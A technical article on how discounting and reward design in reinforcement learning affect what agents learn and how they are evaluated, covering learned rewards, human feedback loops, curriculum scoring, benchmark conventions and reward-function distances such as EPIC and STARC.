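An agent ten steps from the exit would score four times as much if it wandered for 100 steps before leaving. The new return ranks policy A above policy B, at 0.34 to 0.29, but only because it undervalues B's quick successes.

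The researchers' maze example shows the same pattern. After training with LNSS, the value of the right move is 1.48 three steps from the goal, 1.36 two steps away and 0.99 in the last cell, so an agent in the last cell would do better to step back than to finish. The agents still learned the direct route. Their recorded value for stepping back from the last cell was 0, so they had probably tried that move rarely or never.

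Most of the evidence for LNSS comes from simulated robots with dense rewards and a fixed episode length, where the agent can't gain by delaying the end of the episode. With ten seeds per setting, adding LNSS to the DDPG algorithm raised its mean score from 302 to 943 on a finger-turning task and from 1 to 251 on a humanoid walking task. LNSS also usually beat the common alternative of summing five rewards before bootstrapping, though not when used with TD3 on a swimming task.

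Zhong and colleagues also report success on sparse tasks, with final scores above 800. Each step in these tasks gives a reward of at most 1, so the agent must have collected reward on more than 800 steps. These rewards are rare only until the agent learns to reach and hold the right state, unlike a single reward at the exit of a maze. The limitations they mention include early termination, which leaves short windows, and large negative rewards, which can cancel good ones in the average.

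### Rewards trained on the return they bring about

RUDDER and LNSS compute their new rewards by a fixed recipe. A designer can also train the reward itself, by asking whether a policy that learns from it gets a better return on the real task. Let θ be the policy's weights and η the part of the training signal that the system may adjust. One round goes like this:

1. The agent updates its policy with the adjustable signal, which turns θ into θ′.
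2. The new policy runs, and the system measures its outer return, J_out(θ′).
3. Since η affects J_out only through the update, the chain rule gives the meta-gradient: dJ_out/dη = dJ_out/dθ′ · dθ′/dη.
4. The system moves η a little in that direction and starts again.

Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh used this loop in 2018 to learn an intrinsic reward, which is an extra reward that a network computes at each step from the agent's experience. The policy learned from the sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward, while the outer return counted only the task reward. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues extended the outer return over an agent's whole lifetime of many episodes. The learned intrinsic reward can then encourage exploration that raises the return only in later episodes.

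The discount in the outer return limits how much credit the intrinsic reward gets for later successes. If each episode lasts 100 steps and the outer γ is 0.99, a success ten episodes later has a weight of about 0.00004, so the intrinsic reward gets almost no credit for exploration that leads to that success. At γ = 0.999 the weight is 0.37. The loop also depends on some early success, because if neither the old policy nor the updated one ever reaches the goal, the outer return is zero in every run and provides no signal for updating η.

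Zhongwen Xu, Hado van Hasselt and David Silver applied the same idea to γ itself in 2018. Here η contains the inner γ, which the policy update uses, and the outer return uses a separate γ that the designer fixes. If the outer return used the adjustable γ, the system could raise its score on a success-only task by raising γ, without improving the policy. When every step gives a reward of −1, lowering γ can raise the score instead. An agent that never finishes has a return of −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1 at γ = 0, so the system would lower γ to 0, and the agent would consider only the immediate reward.

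With the outer γ fixed, the system can tune the inner γ to whatever value makes learning easiest, as in a sweep of discount factors, but the outer γ still sets the goal. If the outer γ is 1, tuning favors inner values that lead the agent to policy A. Lowering it to 0.99 makes tuning favor values that lead to policy B, which the system would count as a success.

### An update rule learned from many agents

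The learned component can be nearly the whole learning algorithm. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) presents Learned Policy Gradient, a rule in which the system learns both what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, a much larger successor published in *Nature*.

In DiscoRL, a meta-network replaces the hand-written update. Each agent in a large population plays in its own environment and outputs a policy, along with some predictions that have no assigned meaning. The meta-network turns these outputs and the rewards into a loss, which the agent reduces. The system estimates how well the updated agents perform, then uses the meta-gradient of that estimate to adjust the meta-network. The meta-network starts out random, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it.

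Oh and colleagues trained one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections it had not been trained on, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They then added those collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games (Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban). They report that the rule matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks and improved as they added more environments. Some of the predictions that had no meaning assigned in advance came to anticipate large rewards and changes in the policy's randomness, over what the researchers call "moderate time-scales".

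The useful time scale of such a rule presumably depends on the environments and the outer return. A designer who moves an ordinary algorithm from Atari to a task with longer episodes can raise γ. In a learned rule, part of the preference for nearby reward may be encoded in the meta-network's weights, so changing it would require retraining the rule. A quick check is to give the rule a small task like the choice between A and B and see which policy it learns.

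An outer return also doesn't measure some things that matter to whoever uses the rule. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2025) therefore compares ways of learning algorithms on interpretability, training time and the amount of experience needed, as well as performance.

### Trainers who mostly give praise

A reward function can also come from people. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents whose only reward came from a person pressing one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1). A model learns to predict this feedback for each state and action. The agent plans using the predictions as its reward, the person reacts to the agent's next actions, and the model updates again. The designer chooses the γ the agent uses to sum the predicted feedback.

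People who train agents tend to give more reward than punishment. In two earlier experiments with 46 trainers in all, 45 did so and one gave equal amounts. Even trainers whose Tetris agents could hardly clear a line gave mostly reward.

Suppose a trainer's feedback averages +0.5 per step around some loop. At γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever has a return of 0.5/(1−0.99), or 50. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the feedback, so the final step would need a reward above 50 to give a higher return than looping. At γ = 0.7, it would need only about 1.7. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. It is the same as the step-bonus problem in reward shaping, except that the bonus comes from the trainer's feedback and no one explicitly specified it.

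The first experiment used 19 feedback models that earlier trainers had produced for mountain car, in which a car must rock back and forth to get over a hill. At γ = 1, agents trained on all 19 models ended with the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, agents trained on 18 of them did. The agents generally collected more predicted praise as they got worse at the task. However, the trainers had taught agents that considered only immediate feedback, so they had never had to deal with a farsighted agent.

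In the second experiment, new trainers worked with an agent that already used the γ under test. They taught a simulated robot to cross a small grid, where the shortest path takes 19 steps. Success again fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 feedback models contained at least one loop with positive total reward. Trainers adapted to the agent. At γ of 0.99 or more, most gave mainly punishment, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 remarked that the robot responded only to the punishment key. But half of the trainers who gave mainly punishment still created a loop with positive total reward.

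In a third experiment, Knox and Stone removed the end of the episode. When the robot reached the goal, it went back to the start and the feedback continued, so finishing no longer cut off future praise. In a task that never ends, adding a constant b to every reward raises the value of every state by b/(1−γ) and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Performance was about equally good at every γ below 1.

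The farsighted agents had also learned more about the goal. For each agent that had reached the goal five times in training, Knox and Stone blocked the usual path and checked whether the agent could find another. At γ = 0.99, 9 of 19 did, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. This is a good reason not to set γ near 0, even though that also avoids the loops.

The remaining experiments limited how well the agent could plan. The robot in the third experiment recalculated the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. In the fourth, at γ = 0.99, a planner that mostly updated nearby cells took a median of 250 steps to first reach the goal, compared with 70 for the full planner. Praise had raised the values of the cells near the robot, while distant cells still had their starting value of 0, so the robot stayed where it was. The fifth experiment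 returned to mountain car with a similarly limited planner. Making the task continuous saved about 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99, but performance was still best at γ = 0.7 and poor above 0.9.

The sixth added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. Without the pit, a trainer could make the robot hurry to the goal by punishing every step, but with it, constant punishment sends the robot into the pit, as a per-step penalty would. The full planner on the continuous task did best again. On the episodic task, the limited planner did better than the full one, and Knox and Stone suspect that this was only because the limited planner was worse at finding the loops.

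### Choosing practice levels by regret

Return can also determine what an agent trains on. In unsupervised environment design, a generator produces levels, such as mazes with different walls, and the aim is to choose those from which the agent will learn most. Many methods aim for high regret, which is the best possible discounted return on a level minus the agent's own. An impossible level has zero regret, because even the best policy has a return of zero.

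Discounting affects regret even when the system can calculate it exactly. Suppose a perfect agent solves each of two mazes in 50 steps, while the agent being trained always solves the first but needs 150 steps, and fails the second 40% of the time but otherwise solves it in 50. At γ = 0.99, the regrets are 0.39 and 0.24, so the generator favors the maze that the agent already always solves. At γ = 1, the regrets are 0 and 0.4.

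In practice no one knows the best possible return, so methods estimate regret from the agent's own runs. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels, runs the agent on each, gives each level a score and keeps the high scorers in a buffer. The agent then trains partly on levels from the buffer, whose scores change as it improves. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to high-scoring levels. Two scores are common:

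- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the critic's prediction, averaged over the steps of an episode.
- Positive Value Loss (PVL) estimates the advantage at every step, replaces negative values with zero and averages the result.

MaxMC and PVL both depend on the critic, and both can give a mastered level a high score. Suppose the critic is exactly right and the agent always solves a level in 100 steps. At γ = 0.99, the critic's predictions average 0.63 over the episode. If the highest return is an undiscounted total of 1, the level's MaxMC score is 0.37, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. A 10-step level that the agent fails 10% of the time scores only about 0.14. If the system discounts the highest return from the start of the episode, the mastered level scores −0.26 instead. PVL avoids this problem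 but counts noise in the critic's predictions as regret. If the critic's errors are +0.1 and −0.1 equally often, they average zero, but PVL sets the negative errors to zero before averaging, so the score is 0.05.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compares both scores with learnability, defined as p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when the agent always or never succeeds. The study scored 2,500 levels of JaxNav, a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. All methods in the study trained with γ = 0.99.

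MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but it was so noisy that solved levels still ranked high. The study's abstract puts this more strongly, stating that the scores track success rate instead of regret. The levels in the buffers, averaged over training, support the practical complaint:

| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
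|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, PVL | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
| Chosen by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The levels in the buffers were hardly more learnable than random ones. The scores seem to have replaced levels the agent couldn't solve with levels it could already solve.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic is at fault, since it has to predict returns from a robot's limited view of its surroundings. JaxNav also gives small rewards for approaching the goal and small penalties for time and near-collisions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a single final reward. But regret itself worked when they trained only on solvable levels and scored each one by its failure rate, 1−p. The agents then did as well as with learnability. This version of regret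 has no discount and needs no critic, but it requires knowing which levels are solvable.

Their method periodically runs the agent on thousands of random levels and trains it on those with the highest learnability, p(1−p). All methods had similar average success rates across the whole range of JaxNav levels, but when each was evaluated on its own worst levels, the agents trained by learnability did clearly better. The extra runs are practical because the simulator is fast, and they may not be with a slower one.

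The score requires a binary outcome, success or failure. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) points out that p(1−p) is then the variance of the return. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using variance instead when outcomes are continuous. With a discounted return, that variance would again depend on episode length. If the agent always solves a level, taking 50 or 150 steps with equal probability, the return at γ = 0.99 has a variance of about 0.037, roughly the same as for a level with binary outcomes that the agent solves 4% of the time.

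*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because of these findings, while *TRACED* (2025) keeps regret and tries to approximate it better. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also try to improve the approximation. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, they propose a score called Maximised Negative Advantage and report that it identifies challenging levels more reliably than earlier approximations. They also treat the generator as a learner with its own sparse-reward problem, because a single score for a finished level makes it hard to determine which of the generator's choices made the level useful. Their method gives the generator a denser reward, and it outperformed existing methods by more in larger environments.

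## Comparing agents and reward models by their returns

Researchers also use return after training, to decide which of several agents is best or whether a learned reward function resembles the intended one. The return they report for an agent is usually not the one it trained on. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) describes the convention for Atari games: researchers report the average total return per episode up to a step limit, whatever γ the agents used in training. Castro recommends that papers state both the training γ and the evaluation γ (normally 1 for Atari), and use the same evaluation γ for every agent they compare.

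*Habitats* (2026) follows this convention in a system that scores every agent in a population under every other agent's reward function. The agents train with a discount, but their scores are plain sums of rewards. An episode still running at the limit of 100 or 1,000 steps is scored on its rewards up to that point, with no estimate of later rewards.

*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training agents for negotiations and other multi-turn conversations, reports discounted return and undiscounted final reward separately. The final reward rose in all six test environments, so shorter conversations can't explain the whole improvement in discounted return.

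### Checking a critic's predictions

Discounted return is the right measurement for testing a critic that predicts it. If success is certain and 100 steps away, the correct value at γ = 0.99 is 0.37. A prediction of 0.6 is therefore far too high, although it would look too low if compared with the success rate of 1.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver used this kind of check on DQN in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015). Q-learning trains each estimate towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. That highest estimate is often the one with the largest positive error. If ten actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.82 on average. Bootstrapping then passes the error on to earlier states.

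"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compares DQN's value estimates with the returns that actually followed. The estimates are DQN's highest value in each state, averaged over long evaluation runs. The returns are the discounted returns that followed each state when the best trained policy was run, also averaged. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games, though by varying amounts. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the score fell as the estimates rose sharply. The paper's fix, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network but takes its value from an older copy, so an error in one network is less likely to inflate the target. Its estimates were more accurate than DQN's.

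Van Hasselt and colleagues also used game scores to check whether the policies were better, with random play set at 0% and a human tester at 100%. The median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Game scores and the accuracy of return estimates don't always improve together. For example, DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its returns.

The critic learned from rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so the observed returns it is compared with have to use clipped rewards too. If a time limit cuts off the test run, the states just before the cutoff appear to have low returns because later rewards are missing. At γ = 0.99, leaving the states from the last 300 steps out of the comparison removes most of this error. An average can also hide overestimates and underestimates that cancel. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) defines overestimation separately for each state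 and action, as an estimate above the true discounted return of the policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate.

### Short tasks count for more

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one that takes 20 steps and one that takes 200. The first agent succeeds on 90% of attempts at the short task and 50% at the long one, and the second agent succeeds on 80% and 90%. Their mean success rates are 70% and 85%. At γ = 0.99, the first agent has an average discounted return of 0.41 and the second 0.39, so the first agent ranks higher by return despite its lower success rate.

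Within each task, discounting ranks these agents correctly because both take the same number of steps. The error comes from averaging across tasks. A success is worth 0.83 on the short task and 0.14 on the long one, so one percentage point of success rate on the short task counts as much as about six on the long one. Dividing each return by the value of a success on that task would weight the tasks equally here, but real agents differ in speed, so the designer would have to choose a reference length for each task.

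Total return can have a similar problem when games use different scoring systems, so Atari studies rescale the scores. Even then, a few games can dominate the mean. In the study by van Hasselt and colleagues, DQN's mean score was 241% of the human level, far above its median, and Boxing and Breakout contributed 62 of those 241 points.

The choice of tasks also matters. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, on several subsets of the Atari games and found that their ranking could change dramatically depending on the subset. Castro therefore recommends analysing each game separately and tuning agents on different games from those used to compare them.

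### Rewards that already shrink with time

Some benchmarks build a preference for speed into the reward. In MiniGrid, a popular collection of small grid worlds, a typical task is to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The documentation page for this task, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, gives the reward for success as

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit),

and the reward for failure as 0. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) works this out for a version with a limit of 640 steps, where success in 18 steps earns 0.975 and success in 28 steps earns 0.961. An agent that trains on this reward with γ below 1 pays for time twice.

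| Return for a success | 18 steps | 28 steps | Cost of 10 extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid reward, γ = 1 | 0.975 | 0.961 | 0.014 |
| Flat reward of 1, γ = 0.99 | 0.843 | 0.762 | 0.081 |
| MiniGrid reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.822 | 0.732 | 0.089 |

Setting γ to 1 still leaves the time penalty in the reward, and its size depends on the step limit. With a limit of 640, policy A (95% success in 150 steps) has an average reward of 0.75 and policy B (60% in 50 steps) has 0.56. With a limit of 200, the averages are 0.31 and 0.47. A scores higher only when the limit is above about 289 steps. *BabyAI* (2018), which builds on MiniGrid, sets higher limits for larger grids and longer instructions, so the weight of speed relative to success varies across tasks in the same benchmark.

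Some researchers replace MiniGrid's reward formula. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) does so because the reward depends on the number of steps so far, which the agent can't observe, so the same move into the goal can earn different rewards. It uses a reward of −1 per step and a bonus equal to the step limit at the goal. The reinforcement learning library MushroomRL (*Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.minigrid_env*) changes every positive MiniGrid reward to 1, so only discounting by γ favors reaching the goal sooner.

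Readers of a paper need to know which version of the reward it used. An average MiniGrid reward of 0.75 under the 640-step limit could come from policy A, or from an agent that succeeds 77% of the time in 18 steps. MiniWoB++, a set of small web-browsing tasks, also shrinks positive rewards as time runs out. Farama Foundation's *Reward* lists this as the default but notes that most earlier publications used a version that gives 1 for success and −1 for failure. A new agent scored with the default can therefore look worse than an older one with the same success rate. Under the ±1 version, an average of 0.4 means 70% success, so that average isn't a success rate either. MiniHack, a collection based on the game NetHack, has a simpler default, described in its *Reward Function*: a flat reward of 1 for reaching the stairs, with a penalty of 0.01 for any step on which the game clock doesn't advance.

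### When an episode ends

Total return also depends on what counts as an episode. In many Atari games the player has several lives, and software can end the episode when the game is over or as soon as the player loses a life. Castro reports that the libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium end it when the game is over by default, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end it when a life is lost. In experiments with DQN, this choice could greatly affect performance.

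For example, suppose an agent has three lives and a 50% chance of finishing the level on each. Its success rate is 87.5% if the episode ends when the game is over, but 50% if the episode ends when the agent loses a life. If training episodes end when a life is lost, the critic also learns that no reward can follow the loss of a life.

Time limits are hard to compare across papers because other settings often change with them. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested DQN on games of up to 5 minutes from the usual start and on games of up to 30 minutes from positions a human player had reached. Its median score fell from 93.5% in the first test to 47.5% in the second, but the results don't show how much of the drop came from the longer limit. The length of training matters too. Castro cites earlier work in which the ranking of algorithms was highly sensitive to it, and asks researchers to explain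 how the length they chose relates to their question.

### Correlating the returns of two rewards

A designer who has learned a reward function, for instance from human judgements, needs to know how well it matches the intended one. The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) that this takes a lot of computation and can mislead. A good reward can look bad because the training algorithm failed to optimize it, and a bad one can look good because its errors don't matter in the test environment. Suppose the user prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks X first, Z second and Y third. The agent goes to X, as the user wants, but if X becomes unreachable, it chooses Z over Y.

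Episode return correlation compares two reward functions without training a policy. The designer records a set of episodes, calculates each episode's return under both reward functions, and finds the correlation ρ between the two sets of returns. The distance between the reward functions is √((1−ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation.

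Two measures can be positively correlated and still rank policies in different orders. If we pool equal numbers of episodes from policies A and B, success and discounted return at γ = 0.99 have a correlation of 0.68, but they rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Potential-based shaping also distorts the comparison when episodes start in different states, because it subtracts the starting state's potential from each return and so changes some returns more than others. In a task where the agent moves along a line towards a target, Gleave and colleagues compared a sparse reward with a shaped version that has the same best policies. The distance between them should have been 0 but was 0.56, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.37. Starting all episodes in the same state removes this error if the final potential is also the same in every episode.

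The recorded episodes may also leave out the places where the learned reward is wrong. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze where the agent must go around a wall. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. An expert never goes near that spot, so the distance between Mirage and the true reward was below 0.00001 in expert episodes. A policy trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward.

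### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which compares rewards on individual transitions. A transition is one step, from state s through action a to the next state s′. The calculation first removes any shaping, by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

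where S, S′ and A are randomly sampled states and actions. Shaping lowers the reward for leaving s by Φ(s) on every transition, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s cancels it. Adding γ times the average reward for leaving s′ cancels the other part, γΦ(s′), and the last term removes constants. EPIC then samples transitions and converts the correlation between the two adjusted rewards into a distance, with the same formula as before. Shaping a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the result.

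Gleave and colleagues tested this in the maze with four learned rewards. One came from fitting reward values directly, one from comparisons between pairs of episodes, and two from imitating demonstrations using the method AIRL. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from random behaviour, an expert, or a mixture of both. The last column gives the mean true return over nine training runs.

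| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return correlation distance, expert | Return correlation distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fit | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.002 | −5.5 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.360 | 0.020 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.523 | 0.240 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.722 | 0.964 | −30.7 |
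| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | below 0.00001 | 0.166 | −30.4 |

EPIC clearly separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, and its distances varied less with the source of the transitions than those from return correlation. Its distances also predicted which rewards would work after the researchers moved the wall. But the experiment had only four learned rewards, in two distinct groups, so it provides little evidence about smaller differences. EPIC also failed to detect Mirage unless the sample mixed expert and random behaviour. As Gleave and colleagues note, no test of this kind can predict anything about transitions it doesn't cover.

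The choice of sample matters especially for sparse rewards. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if both rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches, EPIC reduces to the correlation between them over the sampled states. Suppose a maze has 100 cells, and a learned reward gives 1 at both the exit and one wrong cell. If the sample covers all cells equally, the EPIC distance is 0.39. If half the sample comes from the exit and 1% from the wrong cell, the distance is 0.10, although an agent could learn to go to the wrong cell in either case.

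EPIC also guarantees that the true return lost by optimizing the wrong reward is at most 16K/(1−γ) times the EPIC distance times the size of the true reward function. K is at least 1 and grows as the sample covers the relevant transitions less well. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is at least 1,600, so the bound is rarely informative unless the distance is tiny.

### STARC and the role of the environment

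Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticize this guarantee because it measures the loss against the size of the reward function. They argue that the loss should instead be measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. That gap can be tiny even when the reward function is large, and they prove that EPIC does not bound this share.

They also prove that EPIC can treat two reward functions as different even when both rank all policies identically. For example, suppose a robot's attempt to open a door succeeds 10% of the time. A reward of 1 for every attempt and a reward of 10 for every success have the same average, so they lead to the same expected returns, but EPIC distinguishes them. DARD, a 2022 successor, uses information about how the environment behaves, but Skalse and colleagues show that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect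 it.

STARC distances remove such differences. One version replaces each reward with the advantage of the action under some fixed policy, such as random behaviour, which averages over the action's possible outcomes and cancels shaping. It then scales the two sets of advantages to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, the distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The worst-case loss is small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large.

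In small random environments, they compared 49,152 pairs of rewards at γ = 0.95. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. A version of STARC that scales and measures differently reached 0.873. The distance is harder to estimate in a large environment. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the correct value was 0. The researchers attribute this to noise that can only increase the estimate. The estimated distance was still smaller for the copy than for a reward with a second target (1.26), a random reward (1.38) and the reversed reward (1.71).

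EPIC and STARC compare two reward functions at the same γ, so the distance from a reward function to itself is always 0, even when a different discount changes which policy is best. The designer has to examine the agents' episodes to find out whether the best policy has changed.

### Reporting success and speed separately

If researchers record the outcome and length of every test episode, they can calculate success rates and discounted returns at any γ without running the agents again. For the agents on the 20-step and 200-step tasks, the results are:

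| Measurement | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the short task | 90% | 80% |
| Success on the long task | 50% | 90% |
| Mean length of successful episodes | 84 steps | 115 steps |
| Average return, γ = 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average return, γ = 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average return, γ = 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Average return, γ = 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The order of the returns changes at a γ of about 0.992. When a ranking changes with γ, the designer has to choose how to weigh success against speed. A ranking that stays the same over a wide range of γ doesn't depend on a precise choice.

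Comparisons of episode length need to separate the tasks. The second agent's successes are longer on average only because it solves the long task more often; the two agents are equally fast on each task. Where lengths vary within a task, the full distribution shows whether an agent is usually fast but has a few very slow runs, which can't be seen from the mean alone. Failed episodes need a separate distribution because they may end early in a pit or late at the time limit.

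The truncation rate is the share of episodes that the time limit cuts off. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time within 500 steps, but one fails by falling into a pit and the other by running out of time. Only the second could benefit from a higher limit. If doubling the limit raised its success rate to 90%, its discounted return at γ = 0.99 would increase by less than 0.001, because the new successes would all come after step 500.

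Castro also asks for confidence intervals and full distributions of returns. With 100 test episodes per task, the gap of 0.014 between the two agents' average returns at γ = 0.99 is smaller than its standard error of 0.021. The gap of 15 percentage points between their mean success rates is almost four times its standard error. These episodes are therefore enough to tell clearly which agent succeeds more often, but not which has the higher discounted return.
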